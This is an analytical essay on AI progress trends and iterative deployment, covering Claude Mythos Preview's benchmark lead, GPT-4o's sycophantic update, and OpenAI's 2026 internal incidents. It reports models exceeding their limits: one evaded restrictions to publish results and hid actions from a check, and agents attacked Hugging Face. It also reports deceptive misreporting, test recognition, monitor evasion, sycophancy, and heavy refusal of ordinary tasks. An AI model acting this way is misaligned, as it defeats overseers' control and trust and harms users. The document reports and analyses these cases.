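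Someone who followed only the public models would have seen no jump that April. Opus 4.7, released 70 days after Opus 4.6, scored 0.95 points higher on Epoch AI's index, while the trend would have added 2.7 points in that time. Anthropic was making frequent, small releases while it had a much better model that was not public. It told the public about that model, but its release schedule did not require it to.

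The lead of 5.1 months also depends on the date assigned to the model. Analysts usually date a model to its public release, but Mythos Preview never had one. Dating it to 24 February, when staff began using an early version, lengthens the lead to about six and a half months, though that version was weaker than the one Anthropic announced. Dating it to 9 June, when Anthropic first sold a model of this class, shortens the lead to about three months. The early date is better for judging how smooth progress was inside the company, and the late date is better for judging how much change the public had to adapt to.

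METR's time horizon might have provided an independent check. The same statistician found that the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon is almost exactly linear in the AECI, and used this to predict horizons of 18.8 hours for Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, a little more than one doubling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks are too short to measure anything longer reliably. The longest task takes 30 hours, so METR could not have confirmed a 40-hour horizon.

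### Measured against other companies' models

Anthropic's trend line includes only Claude models. The writer and investor Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and concluded that the model breaks Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. In his account, Claude models had trailed OpenAI's for some time, and Mythos Preview moved Anthropic from well behind to narrowly in front.

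The public scores mostly support his view. Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, released between August and November 2025, each scored 3.1 points below the best model available at the time. Opus 4.6 reduced the gap to 1.2 points. A score of about 161 on the public index would put Mythos Preview 2.4 points above the previous record. Anthropic would then have moved from 3.1 points behind the leader to 2.4 points ahead, a gain of 5.5 points beyond the ordinary trend. That is nearly all of the lead Anthropic measured, yet the leading score would have stayed close to its trend.

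The estimate of 161 comes from *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published four weeks after the announcement. Epoch AI's public table has no row for Mythos Preview, so the analysis reconstructed a score from Anthropic's published results and Epoch's code. It tried three methods:

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
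| Same, with a better programming test and several missing benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from the AECI scale | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the reconstruction is about right, customers could buy an equally capable general model from another company within three weeks.

The analysis also found that the most striking result was the least reliable. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of that benchmark's trend. But in February OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had defects that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve as written. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 defective ones, which a model could do most easily if it had seen the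 answers in training. Anthropic looked for memorised answers and concluded that they were not the main reason for the gains. On SWE-bench Pro, a sounder benchmark, Mythos Preview was about three months ahead, though by Anthropic's own estimates it was even more likely to have memorised those solutions.

On other benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead was small or absent. It scored 56.8% without web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many academic subjects. The previous best was 46.4%, but scores had been rising so fast that the new score was only 1.2 months ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 slightly beat Mythos Preview on a test of computer terminal tasks, 82.7% to 82%.

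Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that Naam's conversion was meaningful. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, accepted the conversion but thought it was beside the point. Claude models have usually done worse on the ECI than OpenAI's, and he expected Mythos Preview to share whatever weaknesses caused that. He argued that if it overtook the leader anyway, it had broken the trend in the sense that matters for forecasting Anthropic's next models.

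Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right. Governments and the public need to know whether the best available AI suddenly got much better, and on general ability it did not. But the claim that progress inside companies is smooth applies to each company separately, and Anthropic's progress was not smooth that spring. Progress at the frontier can be steady even when individual companies jump, as long as they stay close together and take turns passing each other. If a company that was already leading had made the same five-month leap, the frontier would have jumped too.

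Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of claims about language models, objected on different grounds. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the model was not AGI, was no better at biology than the one before it, and was "tuned to particular things". He was right that the gains were uneven. But a model doesn't have to be AGI to be above the trend, and a narrow leap in a dangerous skill can matter more than a broad one. The hacking tests are the place to look for such a leap.

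### Hacking tests

The sceptical analysis found almost no jump when it pooled results from the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and a benchmark called CyberGym. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th percentile of its estimate for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months.

Five weeks later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a very different result. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one score per model, using a variant of the ECI, and fitted a line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

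Epoch AI says most of the difference arose because there were two versions of the model. Some testers had received an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training finished, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. Scores on several older benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to separate strong models, while the later and much harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym could still do so. The analysis in *How good is Mythos?* was a fair reading of the results at the time, but those results came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic was worried about.

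A seven-month lead in one field is a jump by any definition based on a trend, since even the low end of the interval is a three-month lead. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain, because the two models' intervals overlap between three and five months. Most of the fifteen benchmarks also test one skill, developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw.

The evidence for a jump in finding the flaws in the first place is weaker. The companies in Anthropic's programme recorded many more serious flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on the search. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data over the internet, offers a cleaner comparison because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the same code. Mythos Preview found one new minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better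 at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

### The 32-step network

The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network, the 32-step exercise used earlier to show how small gains in reliability add up. Anthropic estimated that it would take a human expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, while every older model had failed all ten. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 2 of 10.

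The first completion of the network was not necessarily a leap, because Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in its best attempt. If all the steps are equally hard, a success rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to 96.3% reliability on each step (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and a rate of 2 in 10 corresponds to 95.1%. A model that is 93% reliable on each step would complete the network in about one attempt in ten, so it would fail all ten attempts more than a third of the time. Opus 4.6 could have been such a model. An improvement of about three percentage points per step can therefore be enough to go from no successes in ten attempts to three.

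Ten attempts per model are also too few for precise comparisons. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good and three of their twenty combined attempts succeeded, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three were Mythos Preview's.

When *How good is Mythos?* came out, no model had completed the institute's harder simulation, Cooling Tower. Epoch AI reports that the April version of Mythos Preview later did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and all other models remained at zero. Epoch could not include this result in its index because the institute had not published the average number of steps, so the index may slightly understate the lead. Both simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because, as the institute noted, they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

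Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, regards Mythos Preview's hacking ability as mostly the product of continuous improvement. Scores on the older benchmark Cybench had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, he attributes the apparent leap to the measure. If an AI starts at an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year, a test made only of tasks that require an IQ of 120 will show no progress for twenty years and then all of it at once. Mowshowitz agrees with the arithmetic, but replies that tasks with a threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. Alexander's point applies well to the network results but less well to Epoch's index, which estimates ability from tests of many difficulties and still puts the model seven months ahead.

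### Human research or a larger model

Anthropic attributes the upward bend to human research. It interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company admits that this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It says it gave outside reviewers more information.

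The cause of the bend matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. If AI assistance had caused the bend, the next models might bend the trend further. Anthropic gave other reasons for thinking that the threshold was still some way off. Any AI help reflected in the slope up to April could only have come from earlier models, because Mythos Preview had not yet had time to contribute to a successor. Several early claims that it had made major research discoveries proved overstated on inspection, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an idea that a person had specified.

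Staff did report that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Anthropic doubts that this doubles the pace of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power, and estimates that doubling it would take roughly ten times that uplift. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in output would speed up progress by only 1.3 times. Greenblatt has estimated a speedup of 1.75 times for the same gain, which implies an exponent of 0.40, so a 5.6-fold gain would double the pace. Neither estimate is firm, because the survey numbers come from quick personal impressions. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

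Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation based on size. Mythos Preview is larger than Opus, and at any given time a larger model is usually better than a smaller one trained with similar methods. Once Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully, it got two months of ordinary gains and the benefit of the extra size together. The evidence that Mythos Preview is larger is indirect. Companies charge for AI output by the token, a fragment of a word, and tokens from Mythos Preview cost five times as much as tokens from Opus 4.6. The Decoder also takes the high running costs of Claude Fable 5, the public successor to Mythos Preview, as a hint that Fable 5 may be larger than any earlier public Claude model.

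This account is compatible with Anthropic's, since learning to train a larger model is a research advance. Unlike Anthropic's, it also implies that a new Claude model of the older size should fall on the old line, and Opus 4.7 did. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz uses the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as a rough measure of the effect of the change in size. But Opus 4.7 is only one model, and Anthropic hasn't described how its training differed from Mythos Preview's, so other explanations remain possible.

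If the model's size caused the advance, more frequent releases alone would not have made the advance gradual. A company chooses a model's size before training, so Anthropic could have split the gain only by training an intermediate model as well, at considerable expense.

### Whether later models returned to the trend

If the acceleration had lasted, the next models would have been far above the old trend line. Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview on 9 June in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, available to a small number of trusted partners.

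A line fitted to the eleven record ECI scores from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the last record before Mythos Preview, rises 13.4 points a year. Later models compare with it as follows:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (estimated score) | 7 April | 160.4–161.5 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 2.1 |
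| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | about 167 | 2.4 |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 were both on trend, within the measurement error of about three months either way. GPT-6 Astra's lead is no larger than that error.

The steep line in Anthropic's first chart did not continue. At its rate of 67.4 points a year, scores would have risen 11.6 points in the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. On the public scale they rose between one and two points, less than the ordinary trend would have produced. Hacking ability also grew slowly after the leap. On a benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8, the public model of late May, succeeded in 16.6%.

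Anthropic's other public models took even longer to catch up with Mythos Preview. Seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 likewise concluded that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Compared with a path that starts at Opus 4.6 and rises at the general trend of 14 points a year, Fable 5 was 2.7 points above the path in June and Opus 5 was almost exactly on it in July. This pattern fits a one-off gain that ordinary progress absorbed in three or four months.

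Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did not prepare Claude's public users for the gain, because neither model contained it. Most of it reached them at once, in the 4.8-point step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Anthropic did use the interval to prepare, according to Axios, which reported that the company was using Opus 4.7 to test safeguards against cyberattacks so that it could eventually release Mythos-class models more widely.

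Public indices therefore contain this class of model only through Fable 5, and they measure it poorly. Fable 5's safeguards remove the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity, and that it refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test it. The indices also disagree about its lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Fable 5 almost 5 points ahead of any other company's best model, while on the ECI it beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8.

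Opus 5 also complicates the comparison. *Claude Opus 5* describes the model as equal to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests but weaker at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. So a developer can keep one ability below the trend in its public models while their general scores rise normally.

The trend since September is less clear. Epoch AI's September table predates Claude Fable 5.2, but its *Claude Opus 4.7* page, from a later edition of the index with 240 models, lists a best score of 173. The fitted line would not reach 173 until spring 2027. Part of the difference is a change of scale, because the later edition scores older models about a point higher. Even so, a model released in late 2026 with that score would be at least three months ahead of trend, further ahead than Mythos Preview was on the public scale.

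## What developers learned from public and internal use

Iterative deployment assumes that developers learn things from use that tests don't reveal, early enough to improve the next model. OpenAI's record from April 2025 to November 2026 is the best place to check this, because the company published detailed accounts of several failures and journalists reported much of what it left out.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

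In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. Each update combined many small training changes that staff had first tested one at a time. OpenAI intended the 25 April update to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

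OpenAI traced the fault to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals together determine which answers the model learns to give. These signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

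An invented example shows how a modest shift in weights can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 0.5 above. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user feedback, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. At 60% and 40%, it scores 0.02 higher. Training favours the higher-scoring answer, even by a narrow margin, so the model's behaviour can reverse once the main signal's weight falls below 62.5%. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but a reversal of this kind would explain how a series of harmless-looking changes produced an obvious fault.

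The update passed OpenAI's tests. It generally did well on automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, those users seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided launches measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

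Some expert testers who try each model by hand had said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some worried more about the change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a different account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users, and three employees said that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. But A/B testers preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, and OpenAI launched it.

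The two accounts lead to different conclusions about iterative deployment. If nobody had identified the problem, public use taught OpenAI something new. But if the tone team had already identified it, the public complaints only made the company take an internal warning more seriously. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

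OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough complaints and usage data to act, and that night it changed the model's built-in instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, about three days after the rollout finished, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The company later said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and promised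 to announce even subtle ones, because it had not announced this one in advance.

### Harm that took months to notice

The version OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March update, which OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so it kept the version as the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

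The warning signs began in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't establish how many crises the chatbot caused.

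A small test before launch could hardly have measured harm this rare. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update raised that share to 0.10%, detecting the rise would take about 150,000 users in each of two groups by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Among 800 million weekly users, the same rise would affect 240,000 more people.

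This is the best argument for learning from use at scale, but it doesn't require releasing an update to everyone. Two groups of 150,000 make up less than 0.04% of ChatGPT's users, so a staged release could detect the rise while the rest kept the old version. That would work only if the company knew what to look for, but in April 2025 it was measuring whether people liked the answers and came back.

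Developers eventually applied these lessons to a later model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

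More than four months passed between the March update and GPT-5. In that time OpenAI released two more capable models, o3 and o3-pro, before replacing the default one. At its 2026 pace of about one flagship every 54 days, a correction that took as long would also arrive two flagships later.

### Removing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it moved ChatGPT's users to the new model and removed GPT-4o, o3 and other older models at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some people had built their work around a particular model and found that ChatGPT now chose one for them, sometimes a cheaper and weaker one. Others had become attached to GPT-4o's personality. One Reddit user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

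Altman announced on Sunday that GPT-4o would return and that paying users would get a higher limit for GPT-5's slower reasoning mode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported that the old model was back by Tuesday, five days after the launch. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Altman told reporters at that dinner that OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade and hadn't considered some users' bond with the old model.

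The users who protested GPT-5's release were reacting to the loss of a familiar product without notice, not to a leap in capability, since GPT-5 was close to the capability trend. An update that makes a model colder and more accurate may barely change its benchmark scores but still feel like a very large change to someone who confided in the old model every evening.

OpenAI's correction for sycophancy contributed to the complaints about GPT-5. In *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, Roytburg (2025) reports that users found the model colder and harsher than GPT-4o and compared it to an overworked secretary. Some of the warmth they missed was probably the validation OpenAI had meant to reduce. By mid-October, Altman said the company had reduced the serious mental health risks, and customers could choose a friendlier personality. The same month, Nick Turley, the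 head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI learned from public use that validation could harm some people and that many people came back for it.

Altman estimated that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot. With 700 million weekly users, even 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

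OpenAI handled the next retirement more gradually. It kept GPT-4o available to paying users for six more months, then gave 15 days' formal notice in January 2026 that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that feedback on GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share probably understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model and OpenAI may have counted all users, most of whom do not pay.

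Some users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that a few were trying to run their own version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where the model was still available. Platformer had recommended that companies give at least several months' notice before shutting down a model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave about two months' notice when it retired three Claude 3 models in 2025, and some 200 people still attended a mock funeral for them in San Francisco.

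Frequent releases can make this problem worse. A company must use computing power for every old model it keeps available, but removing old models promptly makes users adjust more often. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, including the time after OpenAI brought it back. If each flagship replaced the last at OpenAI's 2026 pace, users would have to adjust to a new model about seven times a year.

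### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when staff began to use it under supervision.

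Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their working environment, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way past. In one test, its user told it to report results only inside the company. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that should have prevented it from posting them publicly, then published them on a public website. In another case, an automated check blocked the model, and it disguised what it was doing so that the check would miss it. It openly stated that purpose in its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

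OpenAI's launch tests had not detected these failures, and the company attributes this partly to the length of the tasks. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time can approve every step of a sequence that has an unacceptable overall result. The longer a model works, the more opportunities it has to find such a sequence. If a model had a 0.1% chance of a serious unwanted action in each hour of work, a one-hour test would almost never show the problem, but a week-long run of 168 hours would show it about 15% of the time.

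OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the observed failures.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had been worse at this as tasks grew longer.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and interrupt.

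OpenAI staff then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The check was limited because the company chose the situations from failures it already knew about, and the model, whose behaviour is partly random, didn't always repeat what it had done before. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

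OpenAI presented this episode as support for iterative deployment. The company did learn from limited use, and it changed the model and its safeguards before giving more people access. But the public was not involved. OpenAI's staff used the model, reported the failures and decided when to resume, and outsiders first read about the failures after the company had made its corrections. The episode supports the claim that safety lessons carry over between versions, but it gave society no experience with the model. It also weakens the argument that a developer must release a system to learn how it behaves.

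Other developers gained something from the published account, which OpenAI hoped would help them prepare. The model had also posted, without permission, a faster method of training a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One entrant, a run of Claude Opus 4.7 by the company Prime Intellect, also used the method and credited it, so an internal model influenced a public contest before the public could use that model.

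Internal use can't teach developers everything that public use can. A few hundred skilled employees can discover that a model ignores limits on its work, but are unlikely to discover that 0.07% of users show signs of mania. The right amount of public exposure depends on whether the danger comes from how a model acts or from how people respond to it.

### Whether corrections survive into the next model

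OpenAI had more to learn about long tasks when it published its July account. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of the company's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation during a cybersecurity test that summer. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and on 20 July, the day it published the account of its long-running model, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible. The safeguards described in that account were for internal use of one model, but the attack came from an evaluation.

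In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of GPT-6 Astra's, while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and the opportunity to exceed its authorised scope. When it launched Astra in September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the commercial product, had gone beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra had done so in none. Sol had gone on sale two days before the attack, so a public model already had this tendency, but OpenAI built the test because of an internal failure.

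A score of zero on such a test is encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI built the test after seeing the failure and strengthened Astra's training at the same time, so the model may have learnt to avoid that kind of failure without becoming more careful in general. Some broader evidence comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which its monitoring flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol. OpenAI also applied what it had learnt from internal use to the public product, adding monitoring modelled on its internal system to every public use in which Astra operates other software.

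The next model was worse again on the problems OpenAI had just worked on. On 28 September, 25 days after launching Astra, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

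Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Asianet Newsable reports that the new model had overcome "laziness", a tendency to give up too early or do too little. A model trained to finish more of its work might also be more willing to exceed its instructions, though OpenAI hasn't said that one caused the other. The long-running model had also been persistent and disregarded limits. If the link is real, OpenAI will have to solve the problem again each time it makes its models more persistent.

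The shelving can count for or against iterative deployment. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the public got the model, which is how the policy should work. But the improvement in Astra did not carry over to a close successor in the same generation, where it should have been most likely to. Robert Trager says iterative deployment works best when changes between releases are minor, but meeting that condition does not guarantee much if an update from 6.0 to 6.1 can undo the earlier gains.

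OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards, and OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.

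Two other findings make it harder to know whether the corrections lasted. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests it recognises, a good score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's recent safeguards depend heavily on monitoring, so a correction that relies on a monitor may become less effective as models improve, even if nobody removes it. Mowshowitz thinks equal scores probably mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading. That is a reasonable inference, but the published scores can't confirm it.

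### How long the public waits

Companies rarely publish the date staff began using a model, so the table gives the earliest date a model is known to have existed or been in use. The gaps may therefore understate the real delays.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | Announced on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
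| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use on 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, through its successor Fable 5 | 105 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Announced in May 2026 | Still internal on 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber risk disclosed on 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Result claimed in September 2026 | Still unreleased on 6 October 2026 | Unknown |
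| GPT-6.1 Astra | In testing by 28 September 2026 | Shelved | – |

The mathematics model wrote the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. Many of them include proofs that a computer can check. Outsiders could examine the manuscripts but couldn't use the model.

The gaps measure different things. OpenAI said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but it then spent months testing and adjusting the model, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tested both versions of o3, said the one OpenAI released differed from the one it had shown in December. Astra was still in training after the July attack, so its final version was probably little more than a month old at release. The delay between finishing a flagship model and releasing it may therefore have shortened considerably since GPT-4, though there are too few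 dates to establish a trend.

GPT-4 also shows that releasing a weaker model first is not always iterative deployment. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022, it had already finished the main training run of GPT-4, which would score about 13 ECI points higher. The 104 days between the two releases gave the public some practice with chatbots and gave OpenAI time to apply what it learnt to GPT-4's later adjustments. But use of GPT-3.5 could not influence GPT-4's main training run. The staged release of GPT-2 was similar in this respect.

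The delay determines how far staff are ahead of the public. Suppose a company's best score rises by *r* points a day, and the company releases each model *L* days after staff start using it. The best internal model today is then the best public model of *L* days from now, so the average internal lead is

*r* × *L*.

The formula does not include the interval between releases. At 14 points a year, *r* is about 0.038 points a day. With a delay of 105 days, staff would be about 4.0 points ahead on average, or two ordinary record-setting steps, whether the company released a model every 73 days or every 18. More frequent releases would make this lead steadier but not smaller. Shortening the delay to 27 days would reduce the average lead to only about one point.

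A company can reduce its staff's lead over the public by slowing its research or by releasing models sooner. Releasing sooner conflicts with safety work when the delay is for testing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's cyber capabilities might reach the company's critical threshold. The delay gave testers more time but kept the public further behind OpenAI's staff.

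Companies also delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a lack of computing capacity. In August 2025, a week after GPT-5's launch, Altman told reporters, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", because OpenAI lacked the capacity. Such a shortage can keep a strong model internal even after it has passed every test, so a release date is a poor guide to when a company reached a given level of ability.

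Keeping a model inside the company is not a complete safeguard either. OpenAI acknowledged before Astra's launch that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as in public use. The long-running model had already reached a public website from inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had devoted its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* to this concern. It warned that companies might use their most advanced systems to automate AI research while the public saw only older products. Progress could then speed up without outsiders noticing, a system with aims of its own could gain influence over the research that produced its successors, and a company could acquire an unusual amount of power. These scenarios were hypothetical. OpenAI's incidents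 in 2026 are evidence that internal models can act against their instructions, but not that such models have taken control of any company's research.

The formula above also assumes a steady rate of progress. If a stronger internal model speeds up work on its successor, *r* rises inside the company first, and the lead grows even if every release stays on schedule. In November, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had met it earlier. OpenAI planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training towards later GPT-6 models, so it did not discard the capability when it shelved the release. In the 75 days between two public versions of Astra, the company built and rejected another.

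## Whether users and defenders keep up

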